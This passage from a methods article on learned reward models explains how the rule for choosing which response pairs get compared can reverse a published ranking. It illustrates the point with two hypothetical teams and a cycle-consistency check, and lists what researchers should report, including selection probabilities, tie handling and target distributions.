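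These effects make it hard to interpret disagreement between published reward models. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found that UltraRM-13B disagreed about 10% more with a Qwen-based Skywork reward than with a Llama-based one, and attributed the disagreement to different training data and annotators. The base models also differ, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. Pukdee and colleagues avoid that problem by using one base model, but their four datasets differ in prompts, labellers and candidates as well as in the pairs compared.

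Melikidze and colleagues' comparison of selection rules comes closest to isolating the effect of the choice of pairs, because they changed the rule while keeping the prompts, the pool of responses and the judge the same. But they used a single automated judge, so the comparison can't measure the effect of disagreement between people.

### Two teams with opposite results

Suppose two teams each collect 3,000 comparisons of responses A, B and C from the same population. The first team's language model produces the three responses equally often. The second team's model produces A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time. Both teams sample pairs of different responses from their models, and the answers match the population's win rates.

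| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of A–B, A–C, B–C | 1,000; 1,000; 1,000 | 2,077; 462; 461 |
| $r_A-r_B$ | −0.15 | 0.25 |
| 95% interval | −0.25 to −0.04 | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| Published order | B, A, C | A, B, C |

Neither team has made an error, and both results are statistically significant. If they publish only their rewards and intervals, each result will look like a failed replication of the other. Readers might suspect the labellers, the training code or bad luck. Collecting more labels would only narrow the two intervals.

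Pooling the data doesn't settle the question either, because the resulting 0.10 lead for A reflects a mixture of designs that neither team chose.

The disagreement is easy to explain once the teams publish their counts and win rates, because the win rates match and only the counts differ. If the first team reweights its data to match the second team's frequencies, it gets 0.25, and the second team can get −0.15 the same way. The teams still have to choose which frequencies to target. The first team's order is appropriate if C is a realistic alternative a third of the time, and the second team's is appropriate if C is realistic a tenth of the time.

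Each team could also have found the problem from its own data. The log-odds around the cycle sum to 2.197, with a standard error of 0.14 in the first team's data and 0.19 in the second's. Teams that each compared only two pairs could not run this test alone, because two pairs don't form a cycle. But if one team compared A–C and B–C and the other compared A–B and A–C, their published win rates would together cover all three pairs, and anyone could run the test.

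### What to report

A reader needs seven things to reproduce a learned reward and to work out what it would have been under another design:

- The candidate source, including the models and their versions, the sampling settings, and any filtering or removal of duplicates.
- The rule that chose the pairs, and whether it used earlier answers.
- The number of comparisons and wins for each pair. If most pairs appear once, counts for each combination of sources are the next best thing.
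- The probability that the system would select each pair, logged when it made the selection.
- The number of ties and how the fit treats them.
- The weight of each comparison, including any cap.
- The target distribution, with the reason for choosing it.

How ties are handled can change a learned reward considerably. Suppose 30 people choose A, 20 choose B and 50 call it a tie. Chatbot Arena's usual method, as Huang and colleagues describe it, gives each win or loss a weight of 2 and counts a tie as one win and one loss, each with a weight of 1. A then has 55% of the weighted wins and leads by 0.20 in log-odds. Dropping the ties, which the platform suggested as an alternative, gives A 60% and a lead of 0.405. Dropping them also reduces the influence of pairs with many ties, which can change the order of other responses if the model is misspecified.

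Public datasets meet this list only in part. Each record in the Chatbot Arena releases that Huang and colleagues used gives the names of the two models and the vote, including ties. A reader can count how often each pair was compared, refit with any one model left out, and apply different weights. Chiang and colleagues also stated their target distribution, which is uniform over pairs. But the records, as Huang and colleagues describe them, don't include selection probabilities. A reader can use the counts to estimate how often each pair was selected on average, but not how earlier votes affected the platform's choice of pairs.

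Eisenstein and colleagues report that a language model with 52 billion parameters produced the responses in the base portion of Anthropic's helpfulness data, which has 44,000 examples. To weight the comparisons towards a different policy, a reader would also need the probability that the model gave each response, which the text of the responses doesn't contain.
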